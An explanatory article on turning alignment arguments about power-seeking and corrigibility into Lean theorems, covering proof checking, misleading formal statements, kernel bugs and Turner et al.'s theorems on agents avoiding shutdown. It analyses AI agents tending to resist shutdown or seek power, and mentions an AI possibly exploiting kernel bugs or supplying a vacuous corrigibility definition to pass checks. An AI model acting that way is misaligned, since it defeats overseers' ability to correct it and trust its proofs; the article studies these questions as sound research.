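# Formalizing conceptual alignment arguments as machine-checkable theorems

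## From an informal argument to a theorem a computer can check

Formalizing an argument means restating its terms in exact definitions, so that its conclusion becomes a mathematical statement that someone can prove or refute. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, have formalized several of the arguments behind worries about advanced AI. A few have also written the result in a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Researchers hope to settle by proof some questions the field has so far argued over in prose.

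### Arguments that people judge by thinking

Plenty of safety research does not need to be formalized. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research has a crisp metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In "normal science", people run experiments and argue about how to interpret them. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because the methods for checking a proof are strong and well established. The rest is conceptual research, which people can't judge by experiment or proof and must evaluate mainly by "just thinking about it". His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. Within alignment, he lists threat models, overall strategies and attempts to say what an agent is.

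The division is based only on how work is evaluated, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A *conceptual alignment argument* is likewise an argument about AI behaviour or safety that people have to judge mainly by thinking it through. Carlsmith rates the human record at this kind of judging as fairly weak, since disagreements in philosophy and politics persist far more than those in the empirical sciences. The reason to formalize such an argument as a theorem is that people can then check it as mathematics, which they have a good record of judging.

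Carlsmith expects the move from informal arguments to machine-checkable theorems to succeed only in part. In an endnote, he allows that AI systems could some day generate alignment theorems for a theorem prover to check, and he would not call that conceptual work. But he thinks much of what formal alignment research now contributes is the formalization itself, which means stating an intuitive idea rigorously, and no formal method can test whether the rigorous statement captures the idea.

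Three claims will recur. The first, about power-seeking, is that agents with very different final goals all have reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any goal. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the general thesis that agents with different goals have reason to use the same means. The second, about corrigibility, is that an agent with a goal has, by default, reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, so an agent that accepts correction has to be deliberately designed. An agent that accepts correction is called *corrigible*. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases its definition from 2015 work by Soares and colleagues, and includes the condition that the agent has no incentive to prevent shutdown. The third, about goal-directedness, is that any sufficiently optimized agent will act as if it were maximizing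 some quantity, because agents that do not are open to sure losses.

The claims depend on one another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats staying switched on as one form of power, since an agent that is off can achieve nothing. Most arguments about power or shutdown assume an agent that maximizes something, and the claim about goal-directedness, if true, would justify that assumption. Tarsney also assumes a maximizing agent but says in a footnote that he is sceptical of the sure-loss argument for this assumption.

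### States, rewards and utilities

Proving anything about agents requires a mathematical object to represent an agent, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, uses a version with a finite set of *states* (the ways the world can be), a finite set of *actions*, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number, the *reward*, to each action in each state. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For a kitchen robot, the state might record where the robot stands and what it is holding, and its policy might be to walk to the kettle whenever its hands are empty.

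Rewards arrive over time, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later ones count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of what follows:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+i+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cup of coffee worth 5 that arrives nine steps from now counts for about 1.94, so a cup of tea worth 2 that arrives immediately is the better choice.

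Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which some branches are choices, others are chance events, and each path ends in an outcome. A *utility function* $u$ gives each outcome a number. The *expected utility* of a plan is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the plan leads to that outcome. For example, a fair coin flip between coffee (utility 5) and nothing (utility 0) has expected utility 2.5, so an expected-utility maximizer prefers the flip to a guaranteed tea (utility 2). The utilities encode the agent's preferences over outcomes and need not correspond to any feeling. They also need not come from a running total of rewards. Tarsney therefore regards the decision tree as the more general setting, since a theorem about discounted rewards already assumes something about the form of the agent's goals.

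### Lean, its kernel and "sorry"

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Its community library, Mathlib, contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in March 2026, according to Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026).

Everything in Lean has a type, which labels the kind of thing it is. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a *statement* as a type, and a *proof* of the statement as an object of that type. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type it was given. The *kernel*, about 8,000 lines of code in the reference version, does this check. Freer and Subramanian stress that everything outside the kernel is untrusted search. The kernel applies the same test whether a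 mathematician, an automated procedure or an AI system found the proof.

A statement can have many proofs, and for most purposes it does not matter which one a reader has, but the statement itself matters a great deal. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended.

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard in Lean and harmless. Users can declare more, but Lean cannot check whether the additions are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows that after declaring a false statement as an axiom, a user can prove that 2 = 5. Users can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which lets them state a theorem first and prove it later. Because `sorry` is an axiom that proves anything, a finished proof must not contain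 it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including `sorry`.

Suppose an alignment argument depends on the premise that advanced AI systems maximize expected utility. The author can write the premise into the theorem as a hypothesis, where everyone who reads the statement will see it, or declare it as an axiom, where only readers who run the command that lists the proof's axioms will see it. The kernel accepts the proof either way, but neither choice shows that the premise is true.

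### The stages

Turning a sentence in an essay into a machine-checked theorem takes several steps, which different people may do. In practice they move back and forth between the steps, often returning to the definitions when a proof fails.

| Stage | What it produces | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal claim | A sentence in ordinary language | By thinking |
| Model | A simplified world, such as an MDP or a decision tree | By thinking, sometimes with data |
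| Definitions | An exact meaning for each word of the claim | By thinking and trying cases |
| Formal statement | A sentence in Lean | Lean confirms that it is well formed; people read it for meaning |
| Proof | An object of the right type | Nobody needs to, given the next stage |
| Machine check | Acceptance or rejection | The kernel does this |
| Reading back | A claim about real AI systems | By thinking, and by evidence about those systems |

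The last stage needs a *bridging premise*: the further claim, which the theorem does not prove, that real AI systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Tarsney's paper illustrates how much work the early rows involve, although his proofs are written by hand and not in Lean. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, on which a convergent means is one that helps "for a wide range of final goals". Because "a wide range" is too vague for a theorem, Tarsney reads it as a claim about an agent whose utility function is drawn at random. He requires the draw to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, and to rule out no region of possible utility functions in advance. Both conditions are meant to express ignorance about what the agent wants. They are reasonable, but a critic could object that developers do not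 choose an AI system's goals at random, and no later step in the proof would answer that objection. Turner and colleagues, who published the best-known theorems on the subject in 2021, made different choices at this stage, using MDPs as the model and a definition of power suited to them.

### A small example: "more options are never worse"

Writers on instrumental convergence count keeping one's options open among the means that almost any agent should want. This rests on the common-sense idea that having more options never leaves you worse off. That idea is about the simplest claim in the area that one can take through every stage from informal argument to machine-checked theorem.

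A minimal model has a finite set of options and a function $u$ that gives each one a value. It leaves out time, chance and other agents.

The definitions take more care than the sentence suggests. "More" cannot mean a greater number. A menu of tea (2) and water (0) has more items than a menu of coffee alone (5), and it is worse. What the common-sense claim has in mind is adding to a menu without taking anything off it, so "more" has to mean that the old set of options $A$ lies inside the new set $B$. "Never worse" has to refer to the best item available, since the average can certainly fall. The claim becomes:

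$$\text{if } A \subseteq B, \text{ then } \max_{a \in A} u(a) \le \max_{b \in B} u(b).$$

If $A$ holds only tea and $B$ holds tea and coffee, the best value in $A$ is 2, the best value in $B$ is 5, and 2 ≤ 5.

In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, the statement and its proof look like this:

```lean
theorem more_options {α : Type*} (u : α → ℝ) {A B : Finset α}
    (hA : A.Nonempty) (hAB : A ⊆ B) :
    A.sup' hA u ≤ B.sup' (hA.mono hAB) u :=
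  Finset.sup'_le hA u fun _ ha => Finset.le_sup' u (hAB ha)
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. `α` is the type of options, `u` assigns a real number to each, and `A` and `B` are finite sets of options. `hA` is the hypothesis that `A` is not empty, and `hAB` is the hypothesis that `A` is contained in `B`. `A.sup' hA u` is the largest value that `u` takes on `A`. The English sentence had no counterpart to `hA`, but Lean requires it because an empty menu has no best item, and `sup'` takes a proof that the set is not empty as an argument. Formalization often exposes gaps like this, where everybody took a condition for granted and somebody has to supply it.

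The last line is the proof. Because $A$ lies inside $B$, any option in $A$ is also in $B$, so its value is at most the best value in $B$. This includes the best option in $A$. LeanSearch, a search tool for Lean's library, finds the same result there as `Finset.sup'_mono`, in a more general form that covers orderings other than the real numbers.

So the theorem is true, and the kernel will accept it. But it is also close to trivial, which a proof assistant does not detect. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 without assessing whether the fact is interesting.

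### Reading the example back

The theorem lacks three things needed to support a claim about AI, such as that an advanced system will try to gain options.

The theorem does not imply that anyone gains, because its inequality is ≤ rather than <. If an agent values tea at 5 and coffee at 2, adding coffee to a menu of tea leaves its best value at 5. Showing that *most* agents strictly gain requires a different theorem, with an assumption about how agents' values are distributed. If every ranking of the options is equally likely and ties never occur, adding coffee to a menu of tea helps exactly half of all agents. Adding $n$ new options to a menu of one helps a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of them, or 90% with nine new options. This result is much closer to the argument that people want to make about power, and all of its extra strength comes from the assumption about rankings.

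The inequality also does not imply that getting the options is worth the trouble, because it compares two menus without accounting for what it takes to get from one to the other. If the trip to the café subtracts 4 from the value of the coffee, the coffee is worth 1 on balance, which is less than the tea, so the agent should stay at home. In this example the trip is worthwhile only if it subtracts less than 3. Delay can also make the trip not worthwhile, as in the earlier example where the coffee arrives nine steps late.

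The hardest gap to close is between an option being useful and an agent pursuing it. The Lean statement contains no agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same gap in Bostrom's original thesis and divides the thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. "More options are never worse" is at most part of Goal Realization. Thorstad adds that even Goal Pursuit would be too weak to support fears of catastrophe, since it doesn't specify how much power an agent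 would pursue or at whose expense.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that $u$ should include everything the agent cares about, scruples included. Robbing the bank then greatly lowers $u$, and the example only repeats the point that options rarely come without drawbacks. For an agent that maximizes such a $u$, an extra option with no drawbacks is never a loss. But the bridging premise must then claim both that real systems will behave as maximizers of some such function and that the function will put little weight on the harm their power does to everyone else. Thorstad doubts the second claim, arguing that current language models already show a good grasp of human morality. Others expect training to leave flaws in a system's goals that nobody detects in time. The theorem has no bearing on this dispute, which is about how training shapes AI systems.

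## What a proof checker guarantees and what it does not

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. But the definitions may not match the English words they formalize, and any added axioms may be false. An author can also prove a different theorem from the one they claim to have proved. In 2026 mathematicians had to work out how to check for such problems systematically, because AI systems had started to produce proofs too long for any person to read.

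### Four questions about a Lean repository

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Lean blog Xena, proposes four questions to ask about a body of Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the right statement? Is the proof valid?

A computer can answer the last three questions, though it may need to be a powerful one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A person has to answer the question about matching statements, because it requires reading the code and knowing what it means.

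Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. In ordinary notation, his Lean code amounts to:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \ge 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The code compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Mistakes that make a statement false tend to be noticed, since nobody can prove it and anyone who tries will probably find out why. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because the proof becomes easier, Lean accepts it, and nothing draws attention to the mistake.

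Sometimes the code doesn't attempt the advertised theorem. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each. Buzzard says around 45% came with Lean code, though he later counts 290 theorems with code, which is nearer 40%. For about 38 of those 290, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a commutative algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

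OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It had only published some code to go with the papers. Buzzard has no particular reason to think the remaining tests would fail, but he objects that nobody had run them for many of the papers. The code is still useful where it covers the right theorem. For example, a kernel catches sign errors in proofs, and a sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

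### How much a person has to read

Matching a formal statement to an informal one can take anywhere from a minute to several months. The time depends on how many new definitions the statement needs, not on the length of the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is the easy case. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which maps complex numbers to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is ½. The formal version in Mathlib is about as short. The exclusion of 1 is a precaution. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one.

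Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, has 17 million lines. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and developers certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Experts had vetted the statement long before, so Alpöge had no chance to word it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. A mathematician who trusts Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$ needs to read only that one-sentence statement and can let the computer check the 17 million lines. This check does not require anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true, and KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody yet did.

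The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read, although its proof is also machine-checked. The theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the *sporadic* groups. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math, which announced the machine-checked proof, took them from Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code that AI systems wrote. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

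Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If the code for one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition admitted groups that it should exclude, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a successful proof would be no evidence against the error.

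Theorems about AI behaviour are more like the classification of finite simple groups than the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib has no vetted definition of power-seeking or corrigibility, so each author has to write one. These definitions may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but alignment researchers don't agree on what power means the way mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means.

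### A false Goldbach theorem that six kernels accepted

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made the more dangerous kind of mistake. He started from Goldbach's conjecture, in the version that every even number $n \geq 6$ is the sum of two odd primes $p$ and $q$. He kept Lean's ordinary arithmetic and definition of a prime, added no axioms and left no `sorry`. He changed only the condition $p + q = n$.

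The change uses the way Lean subtracts natural numbers. Since there are no negative natural numbers, Lean stops at zero, so that 5 − 3 is 2 but 3 − 5 is 0. Writing this *truncated* subtraction as $\dot{-}$, we have $a \mathbin{\dot{-}} b = \max(a - b, 0)$. With ordinary subtraction, $p + q = n$ is equivalent to $(p + q) - n = 0$. With truncated subtraction, the condition

$$(p + q) \mathbin{\dot{-}} n = 0$$

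holds whenever $p + q$ is *at most* $n$. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even number from 6 upwards. When $n$ is 20, for example, 6 $\dot{-}$ 20 is 0, so the pair passes even though 3 + 3 is not 20.

All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then used ordinary integer arithmetic to test the same pair on 999,998 targets, the even numbers from 6 to 2,000,000. The pair was wrong for every target except 6.

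None of the kernels made an error. The statement is trivially true under Lean's definitions, so a seventh kernel would have accepted it too. The experiment is weaker evidence about human readers. Truncated subtraction is a documented feature of Lean, and a reader who knows about it would have a good chance of spotting the trick in a statement this short. Spotting it in 5,600 lines of definitions would be much harder.

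An alignment theorem could contain the same slip. Suppose an author measures reward in natural numbers and defines an agent as indifferent to shutdown if the value of complying minus the value of resisting is 0. An agent that gets 2 by complying and 5 by resisting would then count as indifferent, because 2 $\dot{-}$ 5 is 0. Every theorem about "indifferent" agents would also cover agents with a strong reason to resist.

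### Results that enter as axioms

A Lean file can be free of `sorry` and still contain mathematics that no computer has checked, because authors can declare known results as axioms. They usually do this when proving those results in Lean would take longer than the rest of the project. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method for training neural networks on unlabelled data and proves conditions under which a network recovers the variables that generated the data. The paper reports that Lean has verified all its proofs "modulo standard background lemmas axiomatized from the literature".

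This is a sensible compromise, and it is disclosed. The kernel then establishes only that the theorems follow if the imported results are true as written in Lean. A result that is true in a textbook may be false in Lean if someone copies it incorrectly.

An author might reasonably import Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom, since it has been proven. But if the author copied the faulty version from Buzzard's example, the axiom would imply that $0^3 + 0^3 \ne 0^3$. That contradicts arithmetic, so Lean could then prove any statement, including both that an agent always resists shutdown and that it never does. If the same mistake were in a theorem the author was trying to prove, it would block the proof instead.

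In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran `#print axioms` on Alpöge's five main theorems to rule out such an axiom in the Riemann proof. The command listed only Lean's three standard axioms. An alignment paper that reports a machine-checked result could include the same kind of list with almost no effort.

### Comparator

A program called Comparator automates most of these checks. Someone who wants a theorem proved writes a *challenge* file, which contains the exact statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the solver supplies a *solution* file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only axioms on a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator also compares every definition on which the statement depends,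 so a solver can't succeed by redefining a term such as "prime". It builds the solution inside a sandbox, because a malicious file could otherwise tamper with the challenge.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in that file. Only a small part of the exported material determines what the theorem means. By Sutherland's figures, the challenge and all the definitions it depends on take up about 0.35 gigabytes, compared with 61.6 gigabytes for the proof.

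All of this depends on the challenge stating the intended theorem. Karazoupis's Goldbach proof passed the online version of Comparator because the challenge itself contained the misleading statement.

Reservoir also warns about challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope that the answer will be "true" or "false". The solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step. Reservoir therefore tells users to have a person or another verifier check every definition that a solver supplies. The warning applies to anyone who asks an AI system for a definition of corrigibility under which some reassuring theorem holds. The system could supply a definition that no agent satisfies, which would make any claim about what all corrigible agents do vacuously true.

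### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, both accepted the disproof.

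The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on certain complicated type definitions. A meaningless expression in the unchecked spot could be used to prove `False`, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check that spot, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour later.

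Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared storing full proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system specialising in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught every one. This partly answers Paulson, but the bugs came from a deliberate search, and he was asking about errors in practice.

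De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a release of Lean with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Unless set theory is inconsistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a false statement. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked the proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and a compiler bug could still make the program behave incorrectly. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

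Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean cut up strings, which caused version 4.33.1 to display check marks beside a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with that version, but he also ran separate kernels on an exported copy, which nanoda accepted after 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three.

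Kernel bugs are a minor worry for theorems about AI behaviour. Triggering the 2026 bugs that de Moura describes required sending definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks them first, so an author working in the usual way would not do this by accident. An AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might trigger them deliberately, though Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. Running several kernels on a theorem of a few hundred lines takes almost no time, and the reader's time is better spent on the definitions.

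### When an AI system does the translating

AI systems now write much of this Lean code from text in ordinary language, which is called autoformalization. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that go by this name. In the easier task, a correct formal statement already exists, and the AI system uses a prose proof as a guide to write a proof that Lean accepts. The harder task is to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, so that the Lean version has the same meaning.

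A valid Lean proof of a claim does not show that the prose proof of the same claim is correct. In one of their examples, the claim is that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is nonnegative whenever $x \ge -1$, which is true because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors. Anyone who took this result as a check on the original argument would wrongly conclude that the argument was correct. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code has a strong incentive to repair or replace a bad argument.

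They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. At one step, the prose paper bounds the size of a function and its first $m$ derivatives using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs $m + 5$ and is therefore weaker. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

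Despite these findings, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the prose proof needs its own review, though they do not claim it is wrong. This could matter more for an alignment argument than for a theorem about fluid flow, because people often read the proof to learn *which* assumption makes an agent seek power or resist shutdown. If the Lean proof takes a different route from the essay, the essay may give a wrong explanation for a correct conclusion.

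Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This is because resolving ambiguities can require answering arbitrarily hard mathematical questions. Their argument rules out a translator that handles every possible text, but it does not rule out one that handles nearly everything people write.

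*Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes a system built for a challenge at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The task is to judge whether an informal statement and its Lean version mean the same. Their best system had an F1 score of 0.73 on this task. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a system finds with the share of its findings that are right, so a system at 73% on both would get that score. The system corrected the statements with an accuracy of 0.77, but its overall score, which also covers locating the error and sorting it into one of 28 categories, was only 0.34. Such a system is useful for a first pass over a large repository, but it misses too much to replace a reader.

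Even textbook statements can be unreliable standards for judging a translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translation on 227 statements from university textbooks, and scores separately whether the Lean code compiles and whether it makes the same claim as the original. The release flags 18 of the 227 because they are false as written or lost context during extraction. Translating a false statement faithfully produces a false Lean statement, while silently correcting it changes the claim. Anyone formalizing a loosely worded essay about AI faces the same choice, and the essay's author may not have decided which reading they meant.

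## Theorems about power-seeking

The essays behind the worry about power-seeking, by Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), left choices of this kind open. Tarsney lists the usual examples of instrumental convergence. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it has stopped working, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay in working order. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, since a future self that wanted fewer would make fewer. Money, energy, information, better reasoning and open options help with nearly any goal. Neither essay uses the word "power" much. Later writers adopted it for all of these, because each increases what an agent can bring about.

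By 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the worry was that highly intelligent agents might gain power over people. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had imagined an agent that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, with everyone on it, into computers. The argument for this conclusion needs Goal Realization (power is useful), Goal Pursuit (agents will seek it), and a claim about how much power they will seek. Each published theorem covers part of this argument and leaves the rest to bridging premises.

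### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They revised the paper several times, and most people cite the version from 2021. It uses a finite MDP in which reward depends only on the current state. For a reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best policy for $R$. This measures how well an agent with that goal can do from $s$. Averaging over reward functions from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ measures how well agents can do from $s$ in general:

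$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't control. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot is next to its off switch. It can press the switch and enter the state Off, or go into the hallway and from there settle into one of three jobs (making coffee, making tea or washing up). Off and the three jobs are *end states*, meaning that each leads only to itself. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the POWER of Off is ½, the average of one such number. From the hallway the robot can pick the best of three. The best of $n$ such numbers averages $n/(n+1)$, so the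 hallway has POWER ¾. Turner and colleagues count an action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going into the hallway therefore seeks more POWER than pressing the switch.

The ranking depends on the distribution, though. If $\mathcal{D}$ always gives Off a reward of 1 and every other state 0, Off has the greatest POWER. A theorem about power needs a way to express that such distributions are unusual.

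The definition also assumes that the agent knows its best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They define a variant for agents that know only some policies. Under that variant, an agent can also gain power by learning.

### What "most reward functions" means

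Turner and colleagues count permutations to avoid choosing a distribution over reward functions. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Action $a$ is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with action $b$, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour $a$ as strictly favour $b$. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half. This count becomes a probability only if we also assume that all members of an orbit are equally likely.

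They prove such inequalities by finding a symmetry in the environment. Following a policy from state $s$ gives a record of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The records for all policies describe the agent's options at $s$. These options contain a *copy* of the options at $s'$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every record from $s'$ into a record from $s$. If the agent does better from $s'$ under some reward function, making the same swaps in the rewards gives a function under which it does better from $s$. Different reward functions remain different after the swaps, so those that favour $s'$ can't outnumber those that favour $s$.

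It follows that a state with more options, in this sense, has at least as much POWER for most distributions. A similar theorem covers actions. If two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other, then entering the larger region is optimal for most reward functions. Both theorems hold at every discount factor, but Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy, because the copy has to match step by step.

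The condition is easier to meet for an agent that maximizes its average reward per step (the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1). The length of a journey doesn't affect that average, so only the destinations have to match. For most reward functions, such an agent will end up somewhere other than a given end state, provided it can reach at least one other end state. Models often represent shutdown as an end state, so the theorem applies to shutdown. The result is weaker for other places. A robot tends not to idle forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot on the way to another. It can't leave Off, so if it ends up elsewhere, it has never entered Off.

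### Four end states, 24 permutations

If the robot's four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the hallway has reward 0, there are 24 possible orders. A far-sighted robot goes to the end state with reward 4. Off has that reward in 6 of the orders, so shutdown is best in those 6 and leaving is best in the other 18. The fraction 18/24 matches the $n/(n+1)$ from the menu example, with $n = 3$ new options beside the original one. The theorem guarantees only that leaving is best in at least as many orders as shutdown.

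This count requires the rewards to be distinct. If Off and two of the jobs have reward 1 and the remaining job has 0, the robot is indifferent between switching off and leaving. Shuffling these rewards never makes Off strictly best, and makes leaving strictly best only when Off gets the 0. The theorem is still true, but an indifferent robot might switch itself off often.

A short-sighted robot discounts later rewards. Pressing the switch brings a reward one step sooner than any job, because the robot has to cross the hallway, for no reward, to reach a job. The robot therefore switches off whenever Off's reward exceeds $\gamma$ times the best reward among the jobs.

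| Reward of Off | Best reward among the jobs | Number of orders | The robot switches off if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | always |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | $\gamma < 0.75$ |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | $\gamma < 0.5$ |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | $\gamma < 0.25$ |

Shutdown is still best in 6 orders at $\gamma = 0.9$, in 12 at 0.6, in 18 at 0.4, and in all 24 at 0.2. Because the switch and the jobs are at different distances, the copy doesn't match step by step, and the theorems that hold at every discount factor don't apply. If pressing the switch instead starts a one-step countdown, also with reward 0, the match is exact and shutdown is best in 6 orders at every $\gamma$ above 0. A short-sighted agent can therefore still tend to avoid shutdown, but only if its other options arrive as soon as shutdown does.

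Training need not make the 24 orders equally likely. If it makes each of the 6 orders with Off on top $k$ times as likely as each of the others, the probability that shutdown is best is $k/(k+3)$. Shutdown is more likely than not to be best once $k$ exceeds 3, and at $k = 27$ the probability is 90%. Developers could also unintentionally have the opposite effect. If they reward the robot for chores and give it nothing for being off, Off is always at the bottom and shutdown is never best.

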